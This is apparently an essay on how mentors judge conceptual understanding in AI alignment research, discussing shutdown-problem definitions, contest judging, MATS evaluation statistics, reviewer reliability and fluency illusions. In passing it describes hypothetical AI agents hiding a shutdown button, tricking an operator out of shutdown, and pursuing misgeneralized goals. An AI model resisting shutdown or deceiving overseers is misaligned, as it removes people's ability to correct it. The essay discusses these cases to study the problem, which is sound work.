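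Snyder's conditions therefore separate two ideas that the phrase "indifferent to shutdown" combines. An agent's actions can affect whether someone shuts it down, whereas nobody's plans affect whether it rains. So the fact that people can plan around the weather forecast without trying to change the weather doesn't show that an agent can plan around its chance of shutdown without trying to change it.

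### Understanding the problem without solving it

Thane Ruthenis also won $11,000, in the contest on goal misgeneralization. His entry is about systems that learn to pursue a means to the intended goal instead of the goal itself, as human love for children leads to passing on genes. He added that the values a system learns next may depend on those it already has, so researchers would have to predict its development step by step.

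John Wentworth, who judged the entry, credited Ruthenis with an unusually strong grasp of this issue. He wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes", but that it showed understanding of a part of the alignment problem that people usually understand less well than other parts.

Wentworth separated the question of whether the idea would work from the question of whether its author understood the problem. Mentors need to do the same, since almost every idea a beginner has about alignment will fail. A mentor who judges only by whether ideas succeed will conclude that nobody is making progress.

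Ruthenis had made a similar separation when he listed the limits of his entry. One was that learned values might depend too much on chance for anyone to predict them. Another was that even a perfect prediction would cover only the system's basic urges, not the values it might settle on after reflecting on those urges. Solving the first problem would leave the second, so the list is more informative than a general admission that the idea may not work.

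These comments are weak evidence that splitting a problem is a sign of understanding. AI Alignment Awards published judges' comments only on the seven winners, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 111 entrants split their problem just as carefully and lost. Different judges might also have rewarded something else. When the contest opened, one researcher complained that Soares and Wentworth both belonged to a minority who thought alignment needed a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals.

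### Telling a good split from a list

Beginners often break questions into pieces. In a 1983 study by James Voss and his colleagues, people explained how they would raise crop yields if they were in charge of Soviet agriculture. Specialists on the Soviet Union spent more of their answers working out what the problem was, including its history, and tended to trace it to a few general causes. Students were more likely to name separate, concrete causes and suggest a remedy for each. Expert chemists answered more like the students.

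The students' answers contained many subproblems, so a mentor shouldn't be impressed by the number of parts. The study also suggests that dividing a problem well takes knowledge of the subject. Kuhn found a different pattern with objections, where parole officers reasoned about prisoners hardly better than anyone else. Perhaps raising objections to one's own view is mostly a habit, while dividing a problem well requires knowing what causes what.

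The problem of Soviet agriculture resembles questions about agency more than algebra problems do, because it has no agreed solution. But Voss and his colleagues compared people who already differed in expertise. They didn't follow beginners to see whether they got better at splitting problems into subquestions as they learned, which is what a mentor would most like to know.

A mentor can apply three tests to the subquestions a mentee proposes. They should be *separately answerable*, so that someone can settle one without first settling the others. They should be *jointly sufficient*, so that their answers together answer the original question. And *none should be idle*, so that leaving any one out would make a difference.

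With Snyder's numbers, we can test the two questions separately. Offering an agent actions 1 and 4, which carry the same chance of shutdown, tests whether it takes that chance into account. Offering it actions 1 and 2 tests whether it will give something up to change that chance. The ordinary maximiser and the agent with fixed, equal weights give opposite answers to both questions. A third agent could choose 4 over 1 and 1 over 2, so the answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other.

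Snyder's two conditions contradict each other only if we also require that preferences not be circular. He states this requirement, but a mentee who retells the result might well leave it out. The mentor can ask, "What if I allow circular preferences?" A mentee who understands the result will see that the impossibility no longer follows, and may add that such an agent has the same problem as the tea drinker, who pays to go round in a circle.

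A mentee can check whether each part of a problem is necessary by looking for an agent that lacks only that part, like the robot that hides its button. Suppose the mentee adds a fourth part to the shutdown problem, requiring the agent to understand what shutdown is. It is hard to think of an agent that satisfies Thornley's three parts and is unacceptable only because it lacks this understanding. MuZero doesn't model the possibility of being shut down, and its off switch still works. The problem therefore doesn't need the fourth part, though that part may be interesting for other reasons.

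Some splits look sensible but leave the whole difficulty in one part. For example, a mentee might ask whether the agent knows about the button, whether it can reach the button, and whether it wants to stay on. The first two questions are fairly easy, and the third is the original question in other words. The mentor can ask which part the mentee expects to be hardest and then ask them to split that one.

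### Losing the original question

Splitting a problem can also replace it with one that is easier to divide. In a comment on the AI Alignment Awards list of winners, Ryan Carey argued that the parts people usually split the problem into are not quite what is needed to guarantee safety. He proposed three other conditions: the AI system obeys an instruction to shut down, the people in charge stay vigilant enough to give that instruction when they are in danger, and the system behaves cautiously.

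Carey was drawing on *Human Control* (2023), which he wrote with Tom Everitt. They count an agent as solving a shutdown problem if the people involved can expect to end up no worse than a set baseline. Thornley's definition is about how the agent treats its shutdown button, so the two definitions can classify the same agent differently. A system that obeys its button and never interferes with it meets all three of Thornley's requirements, even if people get hurt because the operator is asleep when it starts to do damage. Conversely, a system that tricks an alert operator out of a pointless shutdown when nobody is in danger breaks Thornley's second requirement, but it may be safe by Carey's standard.

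The two splits divide different questions, so neither is wrong. Thornley asks how to keep an agent from interfering with its shutdown button, and Carey asks what would keep people safe. A mentee could work on Thornley's question for a year and come to believe that solving it would make AI safe. But Thornley himself points out that *corrigibility*, the broader property that Soares and his coauthors wanted in 2015, also requires an agent to repair its safety measures, let people modify it, and keep doing these things when it builds other agents. He presents POST only as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give agents either the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

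A dispute under the contest announcement shows what happens when people don't say which question they are answering. Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on corrigibility, divided the subject into a technical problem of inventing methods and a policy problem of getting people to use them. He considered the technical problem mostly solved and the policy problem far from solved. One reader answered that Holtman's mathematics might solve a toy version, but that the hard part was knowing what a real training process would produce. Another thought that very capable systems would have to search for ways to reach their goals, and suspected that Holtman's methods would work only for weaker systems.

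"Is the technical problem solved?" combined at least two questions, and Holtman and his critics were partly answering different ones. Holtman replied that until someone builds a very advanced system, people can only speculate about how hard it will be to make it corrigible in practice. His distinction between methods and policy was useful, but the disagreement was about methods.

Snyder's result points to another danger, that solutions to the parts may not fit together. Suppose a research group gives the betting condition to one person and the indifference condition to another. The first builds an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, and the second builds an agent with fixed weights. Each has met their own condition, but the group is no closer to an agent that meets both, because Snyder proved that no such agent can exist without circular preferences.

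A mentor can guard against this by asking the mentee to write down the original question before splitting it, and to return to it after answering a part or two. For "can an agent be indifferent to shutdown?", a mentee might write, "It can refuse to give anything up to change its chance of shutdown, but then it will sometimes plan badly, and I don't know yet whether anyone can train a powerful agent to be like this." If the mentee can say only that they have dropped the completeness axiom, the mentor should ask what this means for someone standing next to the shutdown button.

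## Whether mentors agree, and whether their judgements predict later work

Two mentors can hear the same mentee split a problem into parts and disagree about whether the split shows understanding, or they can agree and both be wrong. Checking their judgements requires a *criterion*, an independent standard of understanding to compare them with. Researchers in conceptual alignment haven't settled on one.

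### Three possible criteria

In the discussion under Adam Shimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), a reader argued that someone who has deconfused an idea should need little further effort to formalize it, and that anyone who can't may still be confused. The proposed test is whether they could write a computer program that has the property in question. The program may be useless, but trying to write it shows people whether they understand the idea as well as they think.

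Shimi replied that what counts as success depends on the intended application. Researchers get a lot of use out of ideas such as deception and *convergent subgoals* (aims like acquiring resources, which help with almost any further goal) without having fully formalized them. He also thought that Alex Turner's formal work on power-seeking captured important parts of its subject but hadn't yet settled it.

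Shimi and the reader ended up close to agreement. Shimi granted that someone who has totally deconfused a concept should be able to write it down as a mathematical model, and the reader granted that people can make progress without anything that looks like formalization. Their remaining difference matters for mentors because hardly any mentee has totally deconfused anything after six months. Almost all mentees would fail the formal test, including those who had improved the most.

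The formal test can also pass mentees who are still confused. Shah's utility function, which fits any behaviour, is precise, but it isn't what most people mean by a goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in an essay on automating alignment research that formal methods can't establish whether a formalization captures the intuitive idea. Somebody has to judge that, so the test partly relies on the kind of judgement it was supposed to check.

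Shimi's criterion is easier to meet, and sometimes it is too easy. A mentee who treats a chess program as wanting to win may correctly predict that it will protect its queen, yet still be as confused about "wanting" as before. Two mentors with different applications in mind could also reach opposite conclusions about the same mentee without either being wrong.

A third option is to wait and see whether the mentee later does good research. Outsiders can count papers, but papers take time and depend on funding, colleagues and the choice of project. A mentee who realises that a question is confused and drops it may have nothing to publish. Someone also has to judge whether the papers are good. Carlsmith says people still disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that people had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or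 Paul Christiano. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating research they can check only by thinking and arguing about it, though he doesn't think their judgements are worthless.

### What selectors and mentors record

People who select beginners look for something like the four signs. In 2022, Vivek Hebbar set problems for applicants who wanted to work with him and Nate Soares. In one problem, applicants had to choose an alignment proposal and a specific task for the AI system, then consider two or three well-known arguments that such proposals fail. For each argument, they had to say what it meant for their chosen proposal, whether it was valid, and what loopholes it had.

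In another problem, the applicant had an infinitely fast computer and had to devise a scheme to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. The applicant then had to imagine running the scheme and seeing it fail, and explain how. The answer was meant to include every difficulty the applicant noticed, but it didn't need to look polished.

These problems call for concrete examples, objections and separate subquestions. But there seems to be no published record of how the judges scored the answers, or of whether the best applicants later did better research than the others. No published study appears to have recorded the four signs in a group of mentees and then followed their later work.

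The closest direct evidence comes from MATS, an AI safety research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. In its retrospective on summer 2023, MATS said it wanted to develop depth, breadth and *taste*, which it described as good judgement about research direction, including which assumptions to question and when to abandon a line of research. Taste in this sense is close to what mentors hope the four signs reveal.

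After the following winter's programme, MATS reported that mentors thought 77% of the 56 scholars they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, and that 16% could found a new AI safety research organisation. On average, mentors rated their support for a scholar's continued research at 8.1 out of 10. Checking the accuracy of these forecasts would require comparing them with what each scholar later did.

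MATS (2026), an unsigned statistical analysis of the programme's records, covers mentors' ratings of fellows in a part titled *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* Mentors rated fellows' specialist skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. If these four ratings were unrelated, the best single summary of them would capture about 25% of the differences between fellows. In four cohorts it captured 60% to 69%, roughly what one would expect if each pair of ratings had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6.

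The analysis calls this a *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. That may be right, but the figures don't prove it, because fellows who are good at research may really know more about AI safety. A second pattern in the ratings accounted for another 21% to 23%, so mentors were also distinguishing between fellows on something other than overall quality.

If there is a halo effect, a mentor who is impressed by a mentee will probably also find the mentee's questions clear and examples apt. The four signs would then be one impression counted four times. A mentor can reduce this risk by writing down each sentence that shows a sign as the mentee says it, before forming an overall view.

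When more than one mentor rated a fellow, the analysis averages their scores, which hides how far the mentors agreed. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* provides some indirect evidence about agreement by comparing applicant rankings from 25 mentors or teams with a central score. The rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings match and −1 means one reverses the other, ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, with a median of 0.20.

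This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because each mentor or team ranked only 5 to 24 applicants. If five applicants are ranked at random, the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5, so −0.60 isn't surprising. The central score had also been used to remove many weaker applicants before mentors ranked the rest. Mentors may reasonably want different skills too, so one who needs a mathematician and one who needs a programmer can both be right while ranking the same people differently.

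### Do the programme's judgements predict anything?

MATS fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports rank correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between these grades and mentors' overall ratings in three successive cohorts. Each comparison covered between 72 and 98 fellows, so chance could easily shift a correlation by 0.1, and only the first is close to being clearly above zero.

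The same grades had almost no correlation with whether a fellow later published (0.08, −0.03 and 0.04). The analysis calls these correlations "modest but generally positive", but "zero" would be more accurate. It may also have been too early to measure publications. According to MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, only 12 of 87 fellows in the ninth cohort had published after about six months, compared with 26 of 42 in the sixth after about two years.

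MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* compares application data with mentors' ratings, and application data with publications. None of its eight analyses compares the ratings with the publications, so they don't show whether fellows whom mentors rated highly went on to do better work. It also reports an optional survey in which 123 former participants mostly credited MATS with giving them connections and a stronger CV, and less often with developing their skills directly. If connections help people publish, a mentee's later papers partly reflect whom they met.

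Applicants to MATS also took a timed coding test called CodeSignal. MATS reports that test scores predicted who got into the programme in three cohorts but had practically no correlation with mentors' later ratings of those admitted. The test may be a poor sign of research ability. The correlation may also have been weakened by *range restriction*, because applicants with low scores were less likely to get in and those rejected have no mentor ratings.

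Mentors who choose their own mentees have the same problem. Suppose a mentor accepts only people who ask clear questions in the interview. Some will do good work and others won't, but the difference will have little to do with the clarity of their questions, because they all asked clear ones. The mentor might conclude that clear questions don't matter, despite never having worked with someone who asked vague ones.

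A test closer to conceptual work asked applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compared the scores of 393 applicants with whether any mentor or team later ranked them. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. Selectors could therefore learn little from a good written answer without knowing whether the applicant or an AI tool had produced it.

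Elsewhere, studies of mentoring mostly measure other things. The National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019) drew on a review of 35 ways to assess mentoring relationships in science and related subjects, most of which record the mentee's view. Kumar, Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *METIS*, tested an AI system that mentors students from an idea to a paper. AI judges preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, in 71% of comparisons, and scored how clear its advice would be to a student. The researchers acknowledge that these scores stand in for long-term learning, which they didn't measure.

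### Reliability, validity and the number of judges

*Reliability* is how consistently different judges, or one judge on different days, reach the same verdict. *Validity* is how accurately a verdict reflects the understanding it is meant to measure. Low reliability limits validity by an amount that can be calculated.

In 2010, Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel pooled 48 studies of journal reviewing that covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability was 0.34, where 1 means reviewers agree perfectly and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

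A reviewer's score can be thought of as the sum of a part that other reviewers would share and a part peculiar to that reviewer. A reliability of 0.34 means that the shared part accounts for 34% of the variation in scores. Averaging several reviewers' scores keeps the shared part, while the peculiar parts tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviewers as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single reviewer. For three reviewers, this is 3 × 0.34 / (1 + 2 × 0.34) = 1.02 / 1.68, or about 0.61.

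The highest correlation a verdict can have with any criterion is the square root of the verdict's reliability. For one judge, that limit is about 0.58, even if the criterion is perfect and the judges' shared view correlates completely with it.

| Judges | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation with a perfect criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
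| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

A mentor gains most from a second and third opinion. Going from one judge to three raises the limit by 0.20, while the next seven judges together add only 0.14.

The criterion is usually unreliable too, which lowers the limit further. If research plan graders and mentors at MATS each had a reliability of 0.34, their verdicts could correlate at 0.34 at most, even if both groups were looking for the same quality. The observed 0.23 would then be about two thirds of the limit, and the 0.06 less than a fifth. A fairly strong relationship can therefore produce only a weak correlation when both judgements are noisy. Nobody has published the real reliabilities, however, so this doesn't show that the graders and mentors were looking for the same thing in the earliest cohort.

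These formulas count whatever is peculiar to one judge as error. That could be wrong in conceptual research, where one mentor may see the point of an idea that everyone else has missed. Someone looking only at the scores can't tell this mentor from one who is the only one who is wrong.

The formulas also hold only if judges make their mistakes independently. MATS has described its selection process as a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors and mentors select scholars. This makes sensible use of expertise, but people who choose one another may share blind spots. Three mentors who all learned from the same person to admire formal definitions will agree about a mentee who produces them, which raises reliability without making their verdict more accurate.

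The figure of 0.34 may not apply to mentors. They talk with a mentee for months and can ask follow-up questions, which should help them agree more than reviewers who see only one manuscript. But reviewers in an established field share standards about evidence and method that researchers on agency often lack. Agreement also varied across the studies that Bornmann and his colleagues pooled, and it tended to be lower in studies with more manuscripts.

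### When two committees judge the same work

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has run the most direct test of agreement. In 2014, its organisers gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. The committees accepted a little under a quarter of papers, so if they had drawn lots they would have disagreed on about 35%. They did better than chance, but each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23%, and the organisers estimated that a rerun would change about half of the list of accepted papers.

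Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the 2014 experiment, later looked at how often other researchers had cited the submissions. Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

Citations are a rough measure of quality, and judging papers may differ from judging mentees. But the result suggests that mentors should trust their judgement that a mentee is still very confused about agency more than their ranking of two mentees who both seem good. Similarly, MATS's analysts would use their central score to rule out the weakest applicants, but they don't expect application data to predict performance closely.

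### Better ways to ask for a verdict

Judges may agree more when they compare two pieces of work than when they mark each piece separately. Marie-Josée Bisson, Camilla Gilmore, Matthew Inglis and Ian Jones tested this in 2016 in *Measuring Conceptual Understanding Using Comparative Judgement*. Students wrote an open-ended explanation of a mathematical concept. Experts compared two explanations at a time and decided, without a marking scheme, which showed better understanding. A statistical model turned their many decisions into a score for each student.

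The researchers did this for three topics: p-values in statistics, derivatives in calculus, and the use of letters in algebra. Separate groups of judges produced similar scores. The scores matched other measures of the students' knowledge less consistently, which suggests that judges can agree without measuring exactly what was intended.

This method could be used to judge whether one mentee has become less confused. After six months, the mentor could ask the mentee to answer the thermostat question from the first week again. Two or three other researchers would then read both answers, without dates or names, and say which shows clearer thinking. If the mentor adds pairs from other mentees, the judges can't assume that each pair contains an earlier and a later answer by the same person.

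Unlike judges of mathematical explanations, who share a good idea of what a derivative is, judges of answers about agency may not share a good idea of what agency is. Some might prefer an answer that describes a thermostat's behaviour, and others one that describes its mechanism. Comparing answers can't resolve that dispute, but the mentor can at least reveal it by asking the judges to explain their choices in a sentence. Judges could also be swayed to choose an answer because it is better written.

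Research on hiring supports asking everyone the same questions. Paul Sackett and his colleagues re-examined decades of studies in 2022 and estimated how well different methods predict job performance. Structured interviews, in which each candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a set scale, had a correlation of 0.42 with performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Squaring these correlations shows that structured interviews account for about 18% of the variation in performance and unstructured ones for about 4%.

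The difference is large enough to take seriously, because most conversations between mentors and mentees resemble an unstructured interview. A mentor could ask every mentee for a counterexample to the same claim in the first month and again in the fifth, and decide beforehand what a good answer would contain. A correlation of 0.42 would be too much to expect, however, because employers know what the job involves, and Sackett's figures include statistical corrections that raise them above the raw correlations. These studies usually measured job performance by a supervisor's rating, so even their criterion was mostly another person's judgement.

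### When someone carries the idea out

Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang (2025) compared judgements of research ideas with judgements of the finished work in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts in language processing had rated ideas generated by a language model as more novel than ideas written by other experts. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from one of the two sources. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which reviewers judged without knowing where the idea had come from.

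After people tried the ideas, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. Expert judges had preferred the model's ideas when they saw only the written versions, but that lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on many measures.

This is a warning about judging mentees by their proposals, though it only partly applies to them. Si and his colleagues compared sources of ideas, so they didn't show that judgements about individual researchers fail in the same way. Their projects also ended in experiments that could give disappointing results, whereas a confused idea about goals may never be tested this way. If anything, a mentor in conceptual research should be more worried, because mistaken praise can last longer when no result contradicts it.

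A mentor can run a small test of this kind. Suppose a mentee has spent two months working out what it means for a system to have a goal. The mentor writes down how well they expect the mentee's new account to work, and a colleague who hasn't seen the account picks three systems, perhaps a thermostat, the CoinRun agent and a language model that picks up useless keys. The mentee then has to say what the account implies about each system and what would show the account to be wrong. After a dozen such tests, the mentor would have a record of how often their predictions came true.

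## Clear statements without understanding

When a mentee says something clearly, the mentor tends to nod and move on. This is usually sensible, because an hour's meeting is short and other parts of the mentee's thinking are more obviously confused. But it means the mentor checks the mentee's clearest statements least.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, thinks this habit makes people easy to mislead. By "clarity" he means a feeling, the sense of having understood something. His argument has four steps:

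1. People can't investigate everything fully, so they need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough.
2. They often go by how a subject feels. They treat confusion as a reason to keep going and clarity as a reason to stop.
3. The feeling can occur without the understanding. If people had to check everything before they felt clear, the feeling would be no use as a shortcut.
4. Anything that produces the feeling early can therefore make people stop before they find the flaws.

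The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Nguyen presents as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. He supports it partly with psychological research on *fluency*, the ease with which a person takes in information. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or if they read it in a legible font. Nguyen cites an analysis on which ease is a good guide to truth where people meet more true statements than false ones, but nobody knows whether this is the case for talk about agency. A researcher with a bad theory of goals may also never find out, because there is no obvious failure, such as a bridge collapsing, to reveal the mistake.

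Nguyen writes mostly about people who create a false sense of clarity on purpose, such as promoters of conspiracy theories, but he thinks it can also arise unintentionally. In mentoring, the unintentional kind is more likely. A mentee who sounds clear but doesn't understand has probably fooled themselves first, and stopped inquiring once the idea felt clear. The mentor then stops inquiring too, and each takes the other's satisfaction as a sign that the matter is settled.

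### What the imitation can't do

Nguyen, drawing on work in the philosophy of science, says that someone who understands a subject sees how the facts connect. They can use their model of the subject to make predictions, investigate further and classify new cases. They can also explain things easily and show other people how the connections work.

This is awkward for a mentor, because some of these abilities are close to the four signs, and an imitation of them can look real. Nguyen points out that a conspiracy theory makes things very easy to explain. If scientists reject the theory, the believer concludes that they are part of the conspiracy. The believer feels able to explain everything, and contrary evidence strengthens that feeling.

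A milder version exists in alignment. A mentee who has learned to say "it's just maximising its utility function" can explain an agent that resists being switched off by saying its utility function favours staying on, and one that allows it by saying its utility function favours obedience. The mentee always has an explanation and may feel that agents make more sense now. But the phrase fits any behaviour, as Rohin Shah's construction showed, so the mentee can't use it to predict what an agent will do. A mentor can expose this by asking the mentee for a prediction before describing the agent's behaviour.

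*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) lists three quick tests of whether someone understands: ask them to explain the principle, ask what would happen if something were different, or give them a hard case. The paper treats all three as ways to predict how well the person will handle new problems when there is no record of how they handled old ones. A mentee can fake the first by memorising an explanation, but it is much harder to memorise answers about changes the mentor hasn't thought of yet.

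### What polish does to a listener's judgement

In a famous 1973 experiment on polished delivery, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on game theory and the education of doctors, a subject he knew nothing about. They introduced him as an expert called Dr. Fox and coached him to use invented words, contradictions and conclusions that didn't follow, all delivered with humour and confidence. His 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers, gave the lecture very good ratings.

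The experiment couldn't show that a good performer can make an audience think it has learned something, though people often cite it as proof. Ware and Williams (1974) pointed out a year later, in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, that nobody had tested the listeners or asked them whether they had learned anything.

Ware and Williams therefore ran a better experiment with the same actor. He recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, which covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points in either a lively or a flat manner. They randomly assigned 207 students to watch one lecture each, rate it, and take a 26-question test.

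| Delivery | Teaching points covered | Average test score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 12.5 | 58.0 |
| Lively | 14 | 10.9 | 59.1 |
| Lively | 4 | 9.5 | 53.9 |
| Flat | 26 | 9.5 | 48.7 |
| Flat | 14 | 7.7 | 35.5 |
| Flat | 4 | 8.4 | 34.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students rated the fullest lecture well above the one with 14 points, but when it was lively, the ratings for the three amounts of content did not differ significantly. Lively delivery therefore raised the ratings and also made them nearly useless for telling a full lecture from an empty one.

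Lively delivery also had some real benefit for the audience, because it raised their test scores. This complicates the usual lesson drawn from the study. Students who heard 4 points from a lively lecturer scored as well on average as students who heard 26 from a dull one. They can't have learned the missing points from the lecture, and Ware and Williams suggest that they may have tried harder on the test.

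Forty years later, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad replayed the original video of Dr. Fox's nonsensical lecture to several groups of students for *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014). According to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, Peer and Babad left out the introduction that presented Dr. Fox as an expert, warned some students that people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, and showed the video to graduate students who had been taught game theory. The students still enjoyed the lecture and rated it highly, but when asked whether they had learned anything, almost all of them said no.

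The illusion is easier to produce when the content is real. In a 2013 study by Shana Carpenter and her colleagues, students watched one of two short videos of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. In one, the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes, while in the other the instructor slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more, but they remembered no more than the others. In a second experiment, students also studied a written script, and they again rated the smooth instructor higher but learned no more.

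Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found the same bias with online lectures, and Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reported the same result in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. All three papers agree, but Carpenter worked on each of them, so they aren't independent checks.

Perhaps Dr. Fox's students could tell they had nothing to take away, while Carpenter's had heard a sound explanation and mistook following it for being able to reproduce it. If so, mentors should worry more about mentees who say true things they couldn't have worked out or used than about mentees who talk nonsense.

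No mentor took part in these experiments. The listeners judged a lecturer or their own learning, whereas a mentor judges what the speaker understands and can interrupt with questions. A mentor also knows more than a first-year student, though graduate students who knew some game theory still liked Dr. Fox. It seems reasonable to expect polished delivery to affect mentors in the same direction, but nobody has measured how much.

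Mentees can also misjudge their own progress. In introductory physics courses, researchers randomly assigned students to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated teachers, with the same content and handouts. The students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. A mentee may likewise be happiest after a meeting in which the mentor did all the explaining.

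### How a mentee learns the mentor's phrases

Eliezer Yudkowsky knew at nine that light is made of waves. Years later he spent three days thinking about the wave equation and realised he had never known what physicists meant by "wave". He tells this story in *Guessing the Teacher’s Password*, an essay about students who learn which words earn approval without learning what the words imply.

His main example is a metal plate next to a radiator. The side facing away from the radiator feels warmer, and a teacher asks why. A student who has no idea says, "Maybe because of heat conduction?", because the teacher has used that phrase this term. But conduction gives no reason to expect the far side to be warmer. The student is guessing what the teacher wants to hear rather than thinking about the plate.

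In a related essay, *Fake Explanations*, Yudkowsky explains that the instructor had turned the plate around just before the students came in. The students proposed air currents and strange metals, and nobody said "This seems impossible." This is a story, not an experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often students respond this way.

Even a mentor who dislikes rote answers can end up teaching them. Suppose a mentor asks, "What would change your mind?" and the mentee has no answer. The mentor offers an example, such as a model that keeps giving up its task to raise its score. Next month the mentor asks the same question about a different claim, and the mentee gives a similar answer. The mentor is pleased and moves on. If this happens often enough, the mentee learns that a certain kind of answer ends the questioning, but may not learn what the answer is for. Similarly, the agent in CoinRun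 learned to run right because the coin was always at the right end of the level during training.

This doesn't have to be cynical. A mentee who depends on the mentor for a reference has good reason to learn what the mentor likes, and their beliefs about the mentor may be accurate. Most people learn technical vocabulary by using it slightly wrongly for a while, so a borrowed phrase isn't always a bad start. Yudkowsky allows that "heat conduction" can lead somewhere useful if the student then asks what it means, which equation describes it, and what the equation predicts for this plate. The trouble begins when the mentor accepts the phrase and the mentee never has to ask those questions.

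Shared vocabulary makes clear statements without understanding more likely. Nguyen describes a university where teachers had to record test results under official headings such as "Critical Thinking". The results automatically fed into claims about the department and then about the university's core values. Anyone who used the official terms could justify a course quickly, and colleagues knew at once what to do with the justification. Someone with a subtler view of education had no heading to put it under and got more questions. People who used the official terms seemed clearer mainly because their listeners already had a category for what they said.

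Alignment has standard terms, such as "goal misgeneralization", "dominated strategy" and "reward". When a mentee says "this is a case of goal misgeneralization", the mentor can recognize the idea immediately. If the mentee says "it got good at something that only looked like the job" instead, the mentor has to stop and think, and will probably ask what that means. The mentee who uses plain words may understand just as much, but is the only one who has to defend the idea.

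### What coaching costs

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose 30 of every 100 mentees understand a topic. One of the four signs, say a well-stated objection to their own view, appears in 80% of those who understand it and 40% of those who don't. Mentors then start coaching people to raise objections, which increases the 40% to 70% without improving anyone's understanding.

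| Out of 100 mentees | Before coaching | After coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Understand, and show the sign | 24 | 24 |
| Don't understand, but show the sign | 28 | 49 |
| Show the sign in total | 52 | 73 |
| Share of those showing the sign who understand | 46% | 33% |
| Share of those not showing it who understand | 13% | 22% |

Before coaching, the sign raises the chance that a mentee understands from 30% to about 46% (24/52). After coaching, it raises that chance only to about 33% (24/73), which makes the sign almost useless as evidence. The mentor can also infer less from its absence than before.

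However, this would look like success to the mentor. About half of the mentees used to raise good objections, and now nearly three quarters do. The mentor would discover that nothing else has changed only by checking the mentees' understanding separately.

The assumption that coaching teaches nothing is harsh, so suppose it also brings another 15 mentees to real understanding, making 45 who understand and 55 who don't. If 80% of the first group and 70% of the second still show the sign, it appears in 36 mentees who understand and about 38 who don't, so a mentee who shows it has a 48% chance of understanding. That is about the same chance as before coaching, but 45% of all mentees now understand, so the sign adds hardly anything to what the mentor could have assumed without it. Coaching may be worth doing for the 15 it helps, but the mentor then needs another way to find out who they are.

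### When an AI system supplies the clarity

A mentee can now get a clear question, a counterexample and three objections from a language model in under a minute. What these show about the mentee depends on an assumption that exams have always relied on. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption precisely.

People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the pattern is 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a *keystone* if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept, and no smaller set would do. Asking for a definition is a common keystone. But a keystone works only for minds that misunderstand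 concepts in the ways people do. A language model might answer every question in it correctly and still misunderstand the concept, a failure Mancoridis and colleagues call *potemkin understanding*.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept in three ways. The models failed 40% of the time both at producing an example to specification and at editing one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They scored 0.55 at judging whether a given example fit, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing, so they got a little over a quarter of the answers wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly said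 that its own lines didn't rhyme.

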